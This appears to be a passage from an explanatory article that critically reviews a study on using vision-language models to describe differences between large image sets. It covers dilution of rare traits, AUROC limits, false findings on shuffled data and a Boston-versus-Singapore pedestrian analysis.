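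The questions in that test had two to six images each, far fewer than the 200 in a single pass. In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) asked models to count objects of a given kind across up to 35 images, which is close to what comparing frequencies requires. Every model became less accurate as the number of images grew, and accuracy fell sharply when the objects were spread over several images instead of concentrated in one. However, they accepted only exact counts, and a rough estimate is enough to notice that vests are twice as common in one set as in the other.

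Das and colleagues also found a likely cause. The length of the input seems to matter more than the number of pictures. Accuracy rose when they averaged neighbouring image features so that each picture took up a quarter to an eighth as much of the input, but not when they blurred the pictures without shortening the input. A single pass might therefore improve if each crop took up less space. They tested older models such as Qwen2-VL, so the size of the effect may have changed.

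*ReToken* (2026) covers the case closest to a rare trait, where only one image among as many as 100 is relevant. It adds a step that retrieves the relevant image before the model answers. Its advantage over the unmodified model grows with the number of images and exceeds 20% in relative terms at 50 images. This task is still easier than finding an unknown difference, because the question specifies what to look for.

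Newer models do better on the *ASTERISM* benchmark. Qwen3-VL-32B, a close relative of the model Truetsch and colleagues used, scored 57.2% on the full benchmark, while Qwen3.6-27B scored 66.2%. On a subset of 400 hard questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9%, the highest of any model Cho and colleagues tested. A stronger model might therefore narrow the gap between one-stage and two-stage methods, but none of these benchmarks tests a comparison of two sets of 100 images.

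### Concentration

The differences that matter most for road safety are often rare. Truetsch and colleagues point out that only 42 of the 784,444 vehicles annotated in nuImages are ambulances, yet a self-driving car has to recognise them.

To test for rare differences, they add images from a third set to both A and B. If a set starts with n_S images and receives n_D others, its concentration is

c = n_S / (n_S + n_D).

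A set of 100 ambulance crops mixed with 900 crops of other vehicles has a concentration of 0.1. The third set doesn't overlap with the target set, and the researchers chose it to resemble both original sets so that the added images wouldn't be too easy to tell apart. They ran the test on the 39 annotated pairs that had enough extra images to reach concentrations below 0.001.

Accuracy stays about the same as the concentration falls to 0.5, where half the images come from the third set. Below that, it drops rapidly, and fastest for the single pass. None of the methods describes differences reliably at very low concentrations.

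Purity affects the two-stage methods similarly. If a description was originally true of every image in A and none in B, a concentration of 0.4 reduces the gap to 40 percentage points, as does a purity of 40%.

### Why accuracy falls

Part of the explanation is that the proposer sees so few images. If a share c of the target set shows a trait, the chance that at least one of 60 sampled images shows it is

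1 − (1 − c)^60.

A single image with the trait among 20 may not be enough to prompt a proposal, so the next table also gives the chance that at least one of the three rounds includes two or more. The last column gives the AUROC a perfect detector would reach, assuming the trait never occurs in B.

| Share of A with the trait | At least one among 60 | Two or more in some round | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
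| 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 94% | 0.55 |
| 1% | 45% | 5% | 0.505 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.06% | 0.5005 |
| 0.0054% (ambulances) | 0.3% | almost 0% | 0.50003 |

At the rate ambulances appear in nuImages, the proposer would sample an ambulance in about three of every 1,000 comparisons. Its sample would need roughly 13,000 crops for an even chance of including one. Truetsch and colleagues write that the ranker can effectively aggregate even very sparse differences over the complete dataset, which may be why two stages do better than one. But the ranker can only do this for descriptions the proposer has already written.

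It would also have trouble ranking such a description first. Suppose 100 images make up only 1% of a set of 10,000, and the reference set is diluted in the same way. The right description then has an AUROC of at most 0.505. A description unrelated to the difference has an expected AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.004, so one or more of 30 candidates may well beat 0.505 by luck.

Neither of these calculations explains why accuracy already falls between 50% and 10%. At 10%, the samples nearly always include the trait, and with 1,000 images per set, an AUROC of 0.55 is almost four standard deviations above chance. The models' errors must account for this drop. The proposer may overlook a trait that only two crops in 20 show, and SigLIP 2 is not a perfect detector. If the right description had an AUROC of 0.69 on the undiluted sets, and the added images scored like the reference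 images, dilution to 10% would reduce it to 0.519, only about one and a half standard deviations above chance.

A better detector and a larger sample would both help, but AUROC itself is a poor measure of rare differences. If one set of 784,444 vehicles contained 42 ambulances and another set of the same size contained none, the difference could not plausibly be due to chance, yet the AUROC would be only 0.50003. Counting confident detections would reveal the difference, but only if someone had thought to look for ambulances.

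Flora and colleagues, who scan every image instead of a small sample, report that their approach still works when less than 1% of the images differ. But in their benchmark, the remaining images in both sets are random halves of one pool, so the rare trait is the only systematic difference. Two cities differ slightly in almost everything, from clothing to the angle of the sun. A method that looks for the most characteristic crops would probably return those differences long before the 42 ambulances. The same objection applies to AD-Diff Bench, where the added images in both sets also come from one source.

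### False findings on shuffled sets

On fully shuffled sets, where the original difference no longer exists, the single pass still reported it in 35% of cases. Truetsch and colleagues suggest that it did so because it recognised two kinds of image in the mixture. If so, its true rate of false findings is probably higher. Suppose the original target set showed parked cars and the reference set showed moving cars. After a complete shuffle, a model that detects both kinds has no basis for assigning the parked cars to one set or the other. Either assignment would be false, but only the one that puts parked cars in the target set matches the label. The reverse scores zero and isn't counted in the 35%.

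This also casts doubt on the single pass's good results at low but non-zero purity. It may have reached some of its correct answers by recognising two kinds of image, without comparing how common they are. Dilution is a better test, as Truetsch and colleagues conclude, because the single pass did very poorly at low concentrations.

Models vary widely in how often they report differences that don't exist. In *DiffSpot*, the same 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL reported a change in 18% of the unchanged pairs of screenshots, compared with 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Those two models also found about 31% of the real changes, while Qwen3-VL found 9%, so they were not simply less likely to report any change. The larger Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct never reported a false change, but it found only 5% of the real ones. Comparing screenshots is very different from comparing image sets,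 but the results suggest that the 35% could be much lower with another model.

The two-stage method has some protection against reporting unsupported differences, because the ranker will give the original difference an AUROC near 0.5 on shuffled sets. A single pass returns only an ordered list, so users can't tell from it whether the images support even the first description. Users could get the same protection by scoring the single pass's descriptions with a ranker on all the images.

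### Pedestrians in two cities

Truetsch and colleagues then applied the two-stage method to a question without a known answer. A company that has tested its cars in Boston might want to know how pedestrians in Singapore differ. The target set contained pedestrian crops from Queenstown, Singapore, and the reference set contained pedestrian crops from Boston's Seaport district. Both sets came from nuImages.

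Five of the top eight descriptions concern construction workers or building sites. The three lowest-ranked are people in work vests, people in construction zones and people in T-shirts, with AUROCs between 0.541 and 0.547. Truetsch and colleagues conclude that Singapore has much more construction. They suggest that the company test how well its cars detect construction workers, who may have been rare in the training data, and consider the hazards of the building sites themselves.

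With a perfect detector, these AUROCs would mean that each trait is eight or nine percentage points more common in the Singapore crops. Whether chance could produce AUROCs this high depends on the number of crops. With 1,000 in each set, 0.541 is about three standard deviations above 0.5, but with 100 in each, it is only about one standard deviation above. Both figures assume independent crops. Keeping one image per tracked person prevents a single worker from filling the set, but a road crew of ten still contributes ten crops from one place, much as one patient can contribute many X-rays.

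Truetsch and colleagues checked the descriptions against nuImages' annotations and public statistics, including official reports on Singapore's workforce and Boston's economy. They report validating all eight. But five of the eight concern construction, and some of those five are supported only by a reference to the evidence for the first, so the eight descriptions amount to about four separate findings.

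The checks also differ in strength. The evidence for T-shirts is that Singapore's mean annual temperature is 27.8 °C and Boston's is 11.0 °C. This makes the description plausible, but it would equally support "people in sandals", even if none of the crops showed sandals. If the cars recorded their Boston images in summer, the annual mean would be a poor guide to what people were wearing. Employment statistics have a similar weakness because they cover a whole city's workforce, not the people near the road in one district.

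Annotations from nuImages are much better evidence because they describe the same crops. If annotators have labelled construction workers, one can count them in both sets and compare the shares directly. But this check works only for differences that one could also have found by counting labels, without any image model.

For traits without labels, such as wearing a T-shirt, people would have to label a sample of crops without knowing which city each came from. If the true shares were 30% and 22%, about 470 crops per city would be enough to detect the gap in four out of five studies. The sample should include many different streets and days so that one hot afternoon doesn't skew the result.

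Even a confirmed difference doesn't show that the cars are less safe in Singapore. The company would have to run its pedestrian detector on construction workers and on other pedestrians, at similar distances and in similar light, and compare how often it misses each group. If it missed workers no more often than other pedestrians, the greater number of workers in Singapore would be no reason to retrain it.
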